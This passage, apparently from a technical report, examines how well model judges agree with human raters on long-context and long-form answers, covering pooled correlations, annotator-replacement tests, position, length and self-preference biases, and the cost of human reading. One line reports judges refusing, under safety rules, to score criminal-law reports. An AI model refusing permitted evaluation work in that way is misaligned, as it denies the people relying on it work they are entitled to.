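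Human agreement on those items is perfect by construction, so comparing 0.83 with 1.00 is a bit unfair. The 11% is still informative because people had no doubts about these items. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement separately for items that people agree on and items that they don't. That is hard with only two raters, who will often give the same score by chance. Adding a third and fourth rater would improve LongBench-Chat more than having the same two students rate another hundred answers.

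Even a dozen doctoral students from one university would not represent everyone who uses a chat model. A lawyer and a student may want different things from a summary of the same contract, so high agreement within a group can't show what people outside it would prefer.

### How pooling hides mistakes

A correlation also depends on which answers are in the sample. If some models are much better than others, a judge can get a high correlation just by scoring the better models' answers higher.

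Take six models of clearly different quality, each with two answers. People put the best model's answers in places 1 and 2, the next model's in places 3 and 4, and so on down to 12. A judge gets the order of the models right but reverses the two answers within every model, so its ranking is 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on. Every answer is one place off, which makes each dᵢ² equal to 1:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12)/(12 × 143) = 0.96.

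Of the 66 possible pairs, the judge gets six wrong and 60 right:

τ = (60 − 6)/66 = 0.82.

Both figures are excellent, and yet the judge was wrong every time it compared two answers from the same model. A judge that gets half or all of those comparisons right scores only slightly higher:

| Same-model pairs in the right order | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
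| 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Differences between questions have the same effect. If every model does well on question 12 and badly on question 31, a judge can correlate highly with human raters by giving high scores on question 12 and low scores on question 31, even if it can't rank the answers to either one.

The 300 answers in LongBench-Chat's study make 44,850 pairs. Bai and colleagues don't mention calculating the correlation question by question, so their figures presumably cover all of these pairs. Only 750 pairs, or 1.7%, consist of two answers to the same question. If GPT-4 got all 750 right instead of all 750 wrong, τ would rise by just 0.03. The other pairs compare answers to different questions, such as a summary of one report and a calculation based on another, which users never have to choose between.

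This could explain why correlations above 0.8 coexist with much weaker results on individual pairs. In the 464-pair test by Zhang and colleagues, automatic methods matched the human choice 57% to 66% of the time. Both answers in each pair came from the same model and addressed the same question. The LongBench-Chat study has no such pairs because it has only one answer from each model to each question.

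However, the accuracies near 60% come from other judging methods: LongReward, a reward model, and GLM-4 with the whole document. They don't show how often GPT-4 with a reference and scored examples would pick the right answer from such a pair, and it could do considerably better. The pooling example shows only that a ρ of 0.844 is compatible with an accuracy of 60% or lower.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 ordinary chat prompts from 0 to 100 and compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, it put them in the right order 67.6% of the time. But it gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of the pairs, and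 with ties counted as half right, its accuracy fell to 55.2%.

Most of the variation in scores was between prompts: 74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference scores. This leaves 26% and 19% within prompts, so the contribution of within-prompt agreement to the overall correlation is

√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06.

The other 0.41 comes from GPT-5 and the reference scores agreeing about which prompts tend to get good answers. When GPT-5 had to choose the best of the four answers, it succeeded 31.6% of the time, not much above the 25% from guessing.

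These prompts had no long documents, and the reference scores weren't direct human votes, so the arithmetic carries over to LongBench-Chat but the numbers don't. Landesberg adds that an overall correlation can be appropriate if the goal is only to compare models across many prompts. A judge must be able to rank near-identical answers if a developer uses it to pick training examples or to choose between two versions of one model, but not for a leaderboard that only has to separate a model with an average of 4 from one with an average of 8.

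### Agreement within each question

The simplest improvement is to calculate the correlation for each question separately and then take the average. *Ties Matter*, a paper on evaluating machine translation, sets out the options: *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes a correlation over all scores at once from an average over items and an average over systems. For LongBench-Chat, the average over items would be

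τ̄ = (1/50) Σ τ_q,

where τ_q compares the judge's ranking of the six answers to question q with a person's. A judge gets no credit here for knowing that one question is harder than another. It can still benefit from large differences between the models, so a study should include some answers of similar quality, ideally several from the same model.

Choosing a different average can change which judge looks best. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) combines four ways of grouping scores with three correlation coefficients to get twelve measures. Any two of these measures produced different rankings of a set of evaluation metrics, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when the coefficient did.

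An easy way to find out how much of a correlation comes from differences between the questions is to include a judge that has no information about which answer is better. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses such "sentinel" metrics to test measures of agreement in translation. Two of them give every translation of a passage the same score. If some passages are harder to translate than others, such a metric can still have a positive correlation with human scores over the whole dataset, although it is useless for choosing a translation. For LongBench-Chat, the equivalent would be a model that gets the question and the reference answer but not the answer it has to rate. If its scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the students' scores, GPT-4's 0.844 would be much weaker evidence that GPT-4 can tell good answers from bad ones.

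Two decent answers to the same question will often get the same score on LongBench-Chat, which allows ten whole-number scores. Averaging two runs raises the number of possible values to 19, about as many as GPT-5 used on Landesberg's scale of 0 to 100. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare the two answers directly instead of scoring them separately. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and accuracy with ties counted as half right rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores didn't reflect.

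To measure preference, a study would also have to ask people to read the document, compare two answers without a reference, and choose the one they would rather have received. A judge's accuracy would then be the share of pairs in which it makes the same choice as the reader. The reading takes a long time, but someone who has read a document can compare all six answers to its question, which makes 15 pairs. Readers also miss errors when documents are long, so their preferences would be only weak evidence of correctness. It would make sense to report the reference-based scores as well.

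### Can the judge replace a rater?

Even a well-designed correlation leaves open how high is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace this with a yes-or-no question: would a researcher do at least as well with the model as by hiring another person? The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It works like this:

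1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how close the judge's score is to the scores of the remaining raters, and how close the omitted rater's score is.
3. Let p be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the omitted rater, and q the share on which the omitted rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether p is significantly greater than q − ε, where ε is an allowance for the fact that a model is cheaper than a person.
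5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

For numerical scores, closeness is measured by the root mean squared difference. Suppose three people give an answer 7, 8 and 5, and the judge gives it 7. If the person who gave 5 is left out, the remaining scores are 7 and 8. The judge's distance from them is √((0² + 1²)/2), or about 0.7, and the omitted person's is √((2² + 3²)/2), or about 2.5, so the item counts for the judge. If the person who gave 7 is left out instead, the two distances are equal and the item counts for both.

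Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because experts cost more. These values are generous, since a judge with a p of 70% and a q of 85% is less accurate than the expert but could still pass, given enough items. Passing therefore means the judge is good enough for the price, and a smaller ε suits anyone who cares more about accuracy.

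They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the majority of the experts 68% of the time and pairs of experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. By Bai and colleagues' reasoning, these figures make GPT-4o as good as a human rater, but it didn't beat any of the experts in the test.

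That failure shows that similar agreement rates aren't enough to establish that a model can replace a rater. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o was a bad judge. The MT-Bench sample had only 120 items with about two ratings each, and the experts often disagreed, which makes the test hard for any judge to pass.

Other results support the use of scored examples. On a dataset of summaries rated from 1 to 5, no model passed with a plain prompt, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini passed when given four examples with human scores. Asking the models to reason before answering was less reliable and made the results worse in 45% of cases.

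LongBench-Chat's study can't use the standard test because it had only two raters, and leaving one out leaves only one to compare with. A new study could meet the minimum with three readers, 17 documents and six answers per document, for a total of 102 answers. At the average length, each reader would need about 40 hours just to read the documents. Using more documents with fewer answers each would be better statistically, but the reading would take longer.

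Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, take a different approach and require a judge to pass two tests. They had three trained professionals rate each of 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing it with a reference. The average κ between two of these people was 0.801. A judge first needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Then Han and colleagues calculate its average κ with the three people and convert it to

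z = (κ_judge − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of κ among the human pairs. A z between −1 and 1 counts as human-like.

Of 54 judges, 36 passed the correlation test, but only 27 of those also passed the second. GPT-4 was among the nine that didn't, with a correlation of 0.811 and a κ of 0.723. The judges were given a different version of the task, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4 would fail on LongBench-Chat. But it shows that a judge can have a correlation above 0.8 with human raters and still have less exact agreement with them than they have with each other. Apart from the averages, Bai and colleagues report only a correlation of this kind. The cut-off is rather arbitrary, since three raters form only three pairs and σ is therefore calculated from three numbers.

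Four judges had a z above 1, which means they agreed with people more than people usually agreed with each other. Han and colleagues leave open whether these judges are more reliable than a person or miss subtleties that people legitimately disagree about. Much of the extra agreement could come from consistency. A judge that makes fewer random errors than a person will agree with each person more often than two error-prone people agree with each other, even if it has no special insight.

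Judge's Verdict shares a limitation with LongBench-Chat's study, because its raters also compared answers with a reference. That is fine for the task it tests, since Han and colleagues present it as a benchmark for judging accuracy and asked their raters about accuracy.

### Right or wrong instead of 1 to 10

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents remember what happened in long logs of actions and observations. The logs taken from real tasks average about 57,500 tokens. As in LongBench-Chat, the judge gets a reference answer but not the long text. The judge, Qwen3-32B, has even less to do here, since it only decides whether the answer is correct.

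To check it, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers with the same information, and a third settled disagreements where necessary:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 190 | 7 |
| Judge: incorrect | 15 | 88 |

The judge matched the human label in 278 of the 300 cases, or 92.67%. It would have matched 55.7% by chance with these frequencies, so κ is (0.927 − 0.557)/(1 − 0.557), or 0.83. This is within the range of 0.72 to 0.91 for HELMET's claim-by-claim checks, in which a judge also compares short texts.

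All 300 answers came from one model, GPT-5.2, so the judge couldn't get a high score by telling strong models from weak ones, as it could in a pooled sample from six models. Differences between questions can still help it. But the test gives no direct evidence about answers from other models, which may be vaguer or wordier and harder to mark. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the human raters agreed before settling their differences, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.67%.

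Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of the same answers, about as often as it agreed with people, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 on only 84.7%. Wherever two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, so checking Qwen3-32B against human raters doesn't validate whatever other judge a later user chooses.

A table of this kind also makes it possible to estimate what the judge's mistakes do to a benchmark score, which a correlation doesn't. The judge rejected 15 of the 205 answers that people accepted and accepted 7 of the 95 that they rejected, an error rate of about 7% in both directions. If those rates hold for other models, a model that is right in a share a of cases will get a measured score of

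0.93a + 0.07(1 − a) ≈ 0.07 + 0.85a.

A real gap of ten points between two models would then appear as about 8.5, and a model that is right 95% of the time would score about 88%. The order of the models would stay the same, but it could change if the judge is more lenient towards one model's style than another's. People would have to label answers from both models to detect that.

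## Errors model judges make on long answers

A typical answer in LongBench-Chat is about a paragraph long, but people also ask models to turn long documents into reports of many pages. Long inputs and long outputs cause different problems for a judge. With a long input, the difficulty is checking the answer against its source. A long output is hard to judge even without a source, because it can cover everything except the user's main question, or contradict in section 9 what it recommended in section 2.

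In June 2026, Chen and colleagues published LongJudgeBench, which compares model judges' verdicts on long answers with those of human experts. The verdicts matched 56.4% of the time on average and 67.4% of the time in the best of 32 set-ups, and length alone doesn't explain the errors.

### Six datasets of long answers

The answers in LongJudgeBench average 9,250 tokens, or about 23 pages. The benchmark has six datasets. Chen and colleagues took five from earlier work and built the sixth, RealDeepResearch. The judge gets the user's request and one or more answers, and in some set-ups also a rubric, a reference or both. The table shows the average percentage of verdicts that matched the experts', across eight judges. Qwen3-32B counts as two of the eight, with and without reasoning.

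| What the judge rates | Average tokens | No aid | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in plain text | 18,013 | 54.8 | 70.8 | 62.7 |
| Research reports with tables and figures (RealDeepResearch) | 10,131 | 41.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 28,758 | 54.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 |
| Content of the same surveys | 28,758 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 57.7 | 57.8 | none available |
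| Long reasoning, right or wrong | 3,053 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 |
| Insight in medical reviews | 4,764 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 |

Giving judges a reference raised the overall average from 53.3% to 58.7%. When creative writing is excluded from both figures, about three quarters of the gain comes from the reasoning problems. For those problems, the experts' label records whether the final answer matches the reference, so a judge without the reference has to solve the problem itself. Rubrics helped a lot with research reports. With surveys, they made judges better at rating the structure but worse at rating the content of the same documents. Judges did slightly worse with both a reference and a rubric than with the reference alone.

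The 50% expected from guessing is not quite the right baseline for these figures. If a judge gives two reports the same score and the experts don't, that counts as an error, so a judge that often gives ties can easily fall below 50%. Experts also disagree about long reports. The three who rated the plain-text reports had an agreement of 68.4%, so the judges' 70.8% with a rubric is respectable. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a similar result from only ten pairs of automatically written research reports: GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert 68% of the time, and two experts matched each other 58% of the time.

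To test the effect of length, Chen and colleagues split each dataset into four groups by answer length and ran four strong judges without aids. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, the surveys and the reasoning problems. On the plain-text reports, accuracy peaked in the second-shortest group, and on creative writing some judges were more accurate with longer texts. The declines don't prove that length itself reduces accuracy, since harder tasks may produce longer answers.

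### Covering everything but the question

In one case, a user wanted to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst with the chemistry program Gaussian, but didn't know how the molecule was oriented. The hard part was deciding which way the field should point. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences covered the field's direction. Most of it dealt with Gaussian's syntax, another program, VASP, and other general topics. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

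A judge given a general prompt can overrate a long answer that misses the main point, because each part looks relevant by itself and the prompt doesn't require the judge to work out which part the user needs most. A rubric can make the main point a separate criterion, such as "explains how to choose the field direction when the orientation is unknown", but someone has to identify that point in advance. If the rubric lists only general topics, the judge would still overrate the answer.

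Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, try to separate broad reports from deep ones. They start from a Wikipedia article, follow its links for up to three steps and turn each link into a criterion, which gives about 300 criteria per research task. Breadth, B, measures how many of the main branches a report covers. Depth, D, measures how far it follows a chain of related facts within a branch. The overall score for a task is √(BD), so a low score on either lowers it. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and GLM 5.2 have similar overall scores, 46.1 and 45.3, but Perplexity's reports are deeper (54.1 against 47.1) and GLM's are broader (44.6 against 40.0).

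The judge's decisions on single criteria agree well with human labels (average F1 of 0.893). The method can therefore expose a report that is broad but shallow. It would help less with the chemistry answer, because breadth gives every main branch equal weight, regardless of which one the user cares about. The score also does not penalize padding.

People checking a judge for this error can miss it if they see the judge's scores first. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people reviewed a judge's scores on 254 criteria for research reports and called the score "reasonable" in 97.5% of their individual checks. They saw each score and the judge's reasons before deciding, and it is much easier to accept a 9 that comes with a plausible explanation than to read the report and arrive at a 6.

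Formatting can also make an answer look more thorough than it is. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of short answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullets. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human raters chose it 57% of the time. Stripping the formatting before judging is a simple remedy, but it doesn't suit a dataset like RealDeepResearch, where the judge also has to rate presentation.

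### Confusing similar technical terms

Another user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, which Anthropic had recently released. The answer, about 14,000 tokens long, mainly described how Anthropic's Messages API streams a model's output, which is different despite the similar name. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the answer 8.85, compared with a human score of 5.37.

Unlike in the chemistry case, the judge looked for the main point here but misidentified it. Asking it to read more carefully wouldn't help if it lacks the relevant distinction, but a reference that states the distinction can supply the missing knowledge. References produced a large gain on the reasoning problems, where they could settle the final answer. They made no real difference on the medical reviews, which eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology had compared for insight. A reference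 can't settle which review is more insightful the way it can settle a final answer.

### Preferring a position

Some judges tend to pick whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes last. Chen and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, and so chose a different answer. On creative writing, this happened in 10.6% to 78.7% of pairs, depending on the judge. A judge choosing at random would do this in 50% of pairs.

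The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the results, or to call the pair a tie if the verdicts conflict. LongJudgeBench averages. A judge that picks the same position twice is right once and wrong once, so it gets half a point for that pair. If it reverses itself in a share r of the pairs and has an average accuracy of a, its accuracy on the remaining pairs is

c = (a − r/2) / (1 − r),

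assuming that it never declares a tie. For creative writing without a rubric, this gives:

| Judge | Verdicts reversed (r) | Average accuracy (a) | Accuracy when consistent (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |

Kimi is the most consistent judge but is barely more accurate than a coin toss. DeepSeek changes its verdict in 62% of pairs when the order of the answers is swapped, but when its verdict stays the same, it is right almost three quarters of the time. Swapping the order therefore cancels a bias and also shows which of DeepSeek's verdicts deserve some trust, though it leaves the rest of the pairs without a usable verdict.

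The creative-writing pairs were designed to be hard to choose between, with similar lengths and no factual or grammatical mistakes, so the order of the answers can affect the verdict more. A judge's position bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. On the short summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found only a slight bias in Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench.

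Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B, that almost always repeated their own verdicts but had a strong position bias. Soumik got the best results by combining a rubric and written reasoning with swapping the order of the answers. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but the smaller gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

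### Preferring longer answers

Bai and colleagues report no significant bias towards longer answers in LongBench-Chat, and say that GPT-4 even penalised excessive length. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible because the prompt has a rule against irrelevant additions and the reference answer shows roughly how much there was to say. GPT-4 might not be as strict with a ten-page report, or without a reference.

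Other studies, nearly all on short answers, differ on how strong length bias is and even on its direction. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of twelve judges favoured the longer answer more often than people did. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, all of which used the same rubric. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model did much better on school mathematics when the correct solution was wordy, while four newer ones did better when it was concise.

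Soumik's experiment separates padding from substance. In some pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge should have called a tie. The bias is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In other pairs, the shorter answer was incomplete, and all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. LongBench-Chat's judge is therefore not alone in preferring longer answers, but a different judge may not share that preference.

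Length-controlled scoring tries to remove the bias afterwards. Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. In simplified form, it fits the judge's verdicts to

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ + φ·tanh(d),

where p is the probability that the model's answer wins, d is the scaled difference in length, φ is the judge's taste for length and θ is what remains of the model's advantage. The tanh function keeps extreme lengths from having an unlimited effect. The corrected win rate is the value of p when d is zero. If θ is 0.2 and length adds 0.4, the model wins 65% of comparisons before the correction and 55% after it. A related method, AdapAlpaca, which *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

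Both methods can overcorrect when a question needs a long answer. If a request has ten parts, an answer that covers all ten will usually be longer than one that covers six, and controlling for length removes some of the credit it deserves. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link practically disappeared once the analysis accounted for human scores, because the human raters also scored the longer answers higher. A correction for length therefore needs a set of human judgments to show how much of the judge's preference people share.

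### Preferring its own answers

Self-preference means that a judge gives its own answers higher scores than equally good answers from other models. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers highest for the good reason that they are the best. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two with a regression. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, it is

judge's score = a + b·S + γ·own + λ·family.

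S is the average human score. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. Each judge has its own a and b, so a generally lenient judge doesn't appear biased. γ is the self-preference. In the illustration, a is 0, b is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

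The analysis covered 5,364 answers by nine models, with three human ratings for each answer on each of six qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small, but the bias alone could have produced the 0.02 difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

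If the human scores miss real differences in quality, the regression may count those differences as bias. It can also count a judge's factual errors as favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong because it has learned something false will probably rate its own wrong answer highly, even if it doesn't favour its own work.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges favour their own answers. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative, and replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself. In one dataset of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. Across their experiments, uncertainty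 about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and for judges that gave almost everything a high mark.

Self-preference is therefore probably weaker than early studies suggested, though some judges do have it. GPT-4 scored the LongBench-Chat leaderboard, which includes GPT-4 Turbo, so it may have favored that model. GPT-4's average scores closely match the human ones, which is mildly reassuring, but Bai and colleagues don't say whether the six models in their human study included a GPT model.

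With human scores for similar answers, a developer can estimate γ and λ and subtract them. The estimates don't transfer well between tasks, since most judges in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues showed more self-preference on open questions than on summaries. When there are no human scores, the same researchers suggest a panel of judges from several families. A panel reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism, but its verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, majority votes did no better than the best single judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study that found same-family preference in rubric-based judging too, so a rubric isn't a full remedy either.

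### Giving no verdict

Judge models sometimes fail to produce a judgment at all. The four surveys on a typical topic in LongJudgeBench total about 115,000 tokens, and the judge has to rank them in a single prompt. Adding a reference and a rubric can push the prompt past a context window of 128,000 tokens. Safety rules also led some judges to refuse to score reports on criminal law.

Chen and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error, so a judge that gives a verdict in 90% of cases and is right in 70% of those scores 63%. This is reasonable for choosing a judge, but in a benchmark that compares chat models, a judge's refusal shouldn't lower the score of the model being judged. Larger context windows prevent most overflows. When a judge refuses, a second judge can replace it, but the second judge should then score every model's answer to that question, since two judges may differ in strictness.

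### Labels from another model judge

*Long-form RewardBench* also tests judges on long answers. Its answers average around 3,000 tokens, and most are shorter than those in LongJudgeBench. It covers general questions, questions with retrieved passages, chat, writing and mathematics. Outside mathematics, the judge has to find the best of four answers. Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias, but it produced many ties, as in Landesberg's tests, and ties count as errors here. GPT-4.1 was right 74.6% of the time when it chose the best answer directly and 53.1% when it scored each one.

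Chen and colleagues object that the benchmark is circular. In the four categories other than mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the chosen answer beat the other three. If both models give too much credit for surface coverage, a judge with the same fault will agree with the labels more often than a better judge will. The chosen answers in these categories are on average 33% to 55% longer than the rejected ones. Detail is valuable in long answers, as the benchmark's makers point out, but the labels can't show whether people would have made the same choices. GPT-4o got only 60.9%, so the benchmark doesn't simply reward the model that did the labelling. Having experts label a few hundred of the items would show how serious the problem is.

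One part of the benchmark largely avoids the objection because its labels come from planted errors. The researchers generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each, inserting false or harmful statements into one copy and correct or harmless ones at the same places in the other, one per 1,000 tokens. The judge had to pick the clean copy. GPT-4o did worse as the answers grew longer, and worst when the errors were in the middle. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was hardly affected by length but detected errors near the end more often.

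Because the kind and density of errors stayed the same, this is better evidence that length itself can hurt a judge than the mixed trends in LongJudgeBench. Checking each statement separately, as LongReward does, should help with planted facts like these, but not with contradictions between two plausible statements in distant sections.

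## What human raters can check in a very long document

Researchers test model judges by comparing them with human raters, so the results depend on how well the raters judged. Human raters easily notice a broken format, and they can usually catch a wrong name. But they can't tell what an answer about a long document leaves out unless they know the document, and few studies pay anyone to read it. Some of the best human data therefore comes from people who had already read the documents for pleasure.

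### The price of reading

Reading all fifty documents in LongBench-Chat takes one rater about 120 hours, or three working weeks. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) paid freelance raters $15 to $20 an hour in *LongEval*. At that rate, having two raters read every document would cost $3,600 to $4,800. Using lawyers at $150 an hour would cost about $36,000, whereas one run of the GPT-4 judge cost about a dollar.

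Raters also forget what they read. If a new model comes out six months later, they have to reread at least part of each document to judge its answers.

Most researchers avoid the expense of having people rate long summaries. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summarization datasets whose summaries average at least 150 words. In 101 of them, nobody rated any summaries by hand, and in another 17, people rated only short ones. In the other 44, people rated long summaries, but only 12 of those papers report how well the raters agreed.

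### Readers who already knew the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided having raters read whole books for the study by hiring 14 people who had already read them. They bought electronic copies of 26 recent books these people had read, nearly all novels. Most had come out in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. They could search the full text as they worked.

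Each reader received $200 per book and took about 11 hours to check the claims in its five summaries. That is more than five minutes per claim, even though the reader already knew the story. The books average 121,000 tokens, which would take a new reader roughly six hours, so checking the claims took nearly twice as long as reading the book would.

Kim and colleagues found a second person who had read two of the books. The two readers gave the same label to 91.3% of 115 claims, with a κ of 0.62. The κ is much lower than the percentage because they labeled most claims faithful, so they would agree on about 77% by chance. This is good agreement for whole novels, but it comes from only two books.

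The readers' labels make a hard test for automatic checkers. Kim and colleagues used 723 claims about seven of the shorter books, of which the readers had marked 69 as unfaithful. The table shows how well each checker picked out those 69:

| Checker | What it received besides the claim | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nothing | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by a search program | 0.25 |
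| GPT-4 Turbo | The human reader's quotations | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.58 |

A program that flagged every claim would also get 0.17. Even the best checker was too unreliable to replace the readers. Half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, so no single sentence in the book contradicted them.

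Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, had models write new summaries of 22 of these books and tested newer checkers on 734 claims. Given the whole book, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 31% of the unsupported claims and GPT-4.1 Mini caught 18%. The summaries were built up in stages, and VeriTrail, their own method, traces a claim back through the intermediate summaries to sentences in the book. Running on GPT-4o, it caught 87% of the unsupported claims when one negative verdict was enough to reject a claim, but more than half of its rejections were wrong. When it needed three negative verdicts in a row, it caught 71%, and about a quarter of its rejections were wrong.

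These checkers run on models from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better. The claims from *FABLES* would be a good test of this, because their labels don't depend on a model or a reference answer.

### Experts with fifteen minutes

LongBench v2, the multiple-choice benchmark, shows what educated people can do without reading everything. Bai and colleagues gave reviewers the original files, let them use search tools, and allowed them to answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes. The reviewers answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and gave up on 8%.

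The median document has 54,000 words and would take more than three and a half hours to read, so a person can read only about 7% of it in 15 minutes. The reviewers were therefore searching the text rather than reading it all, which may be why their scores didn't fall with length. They got 47% right on texts below 32,000 words, 59% on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 words, and 54% on longer ones. These figures don't show that length is harmless, because the mix of tasks also changes with length.

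People could probably score higher than the reviewers' 53.7%. If a reviewer answered a question correctly within three minutes, its author had to make it harder, which removed easy successes from the human score. Reviewers also received 25 yuan per question, however long they took, so they had little reason to persist. On questions about sets of academic papers, their median time was 6.1 minutes and they got 22% right, slightly worse than guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview scored higher overall, at 57.7%, but only against people who hadn't read the documents.

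A rater who uses a search box for a few minutes costs much less than one who reads the whole document, but would miss many of the answers in LongBench v2. The same rater would presumably have similar trouble telling whether a model's answer to one of these questions is right.

### Why an omission is hard to verify

How much of the document a rater needs depends on the error. Suppose a model answers a question about a long contract:

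| Error in the answer | Where the rater has to look |
|---|---|
| It has seven bullet points, and the user asked for five | The request and the answer |
| It gives the notice period as 90 days, then as 60 | The answer |
| It gives the wrong amount for the deposit | One passage, which a search for "deposit" will probably find |
| It invents a duty to return equipment | Every place where such a duty could be |
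| It says that there is no penalty clause, but there is one under another name | Potentially the whole contract |
| It leaves out an exception that applies to the user | Potentially the whole contract |
| It spends most of its length on a minor annex | The whole contract |

Raters can catch the first two errors without the document if the answer is short. The wrong deposit takes a little work to check, but they can search the document for a term from the answer and need to read only one passage. An invented duty is harder to catch because they are looking for something that isn't there. Raters told Krishna and colleagues that they had to search a source thoroughly before they could confidently mark a claim as incorrect.

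When an answer omits something, the rater has nothing to search for. If someone finds a relevant passage that the answer left out, such as an exception, that passage is enough to prove the omission. Until then, the rater can't tell whether the answer is complete without going through the whole document.

A rater who reads for 15 minutes covers about a tenth of an average LongBench-Chat document. If an answer omits a point that could be anywhere in the document, the rater has about a 10% chance of seeing that point. If it matters only in combination with a second passage elsewhere, the chance of seeing both is about 1%. Searching for likely words improves these odds, but only if the rater guesses the right ones.

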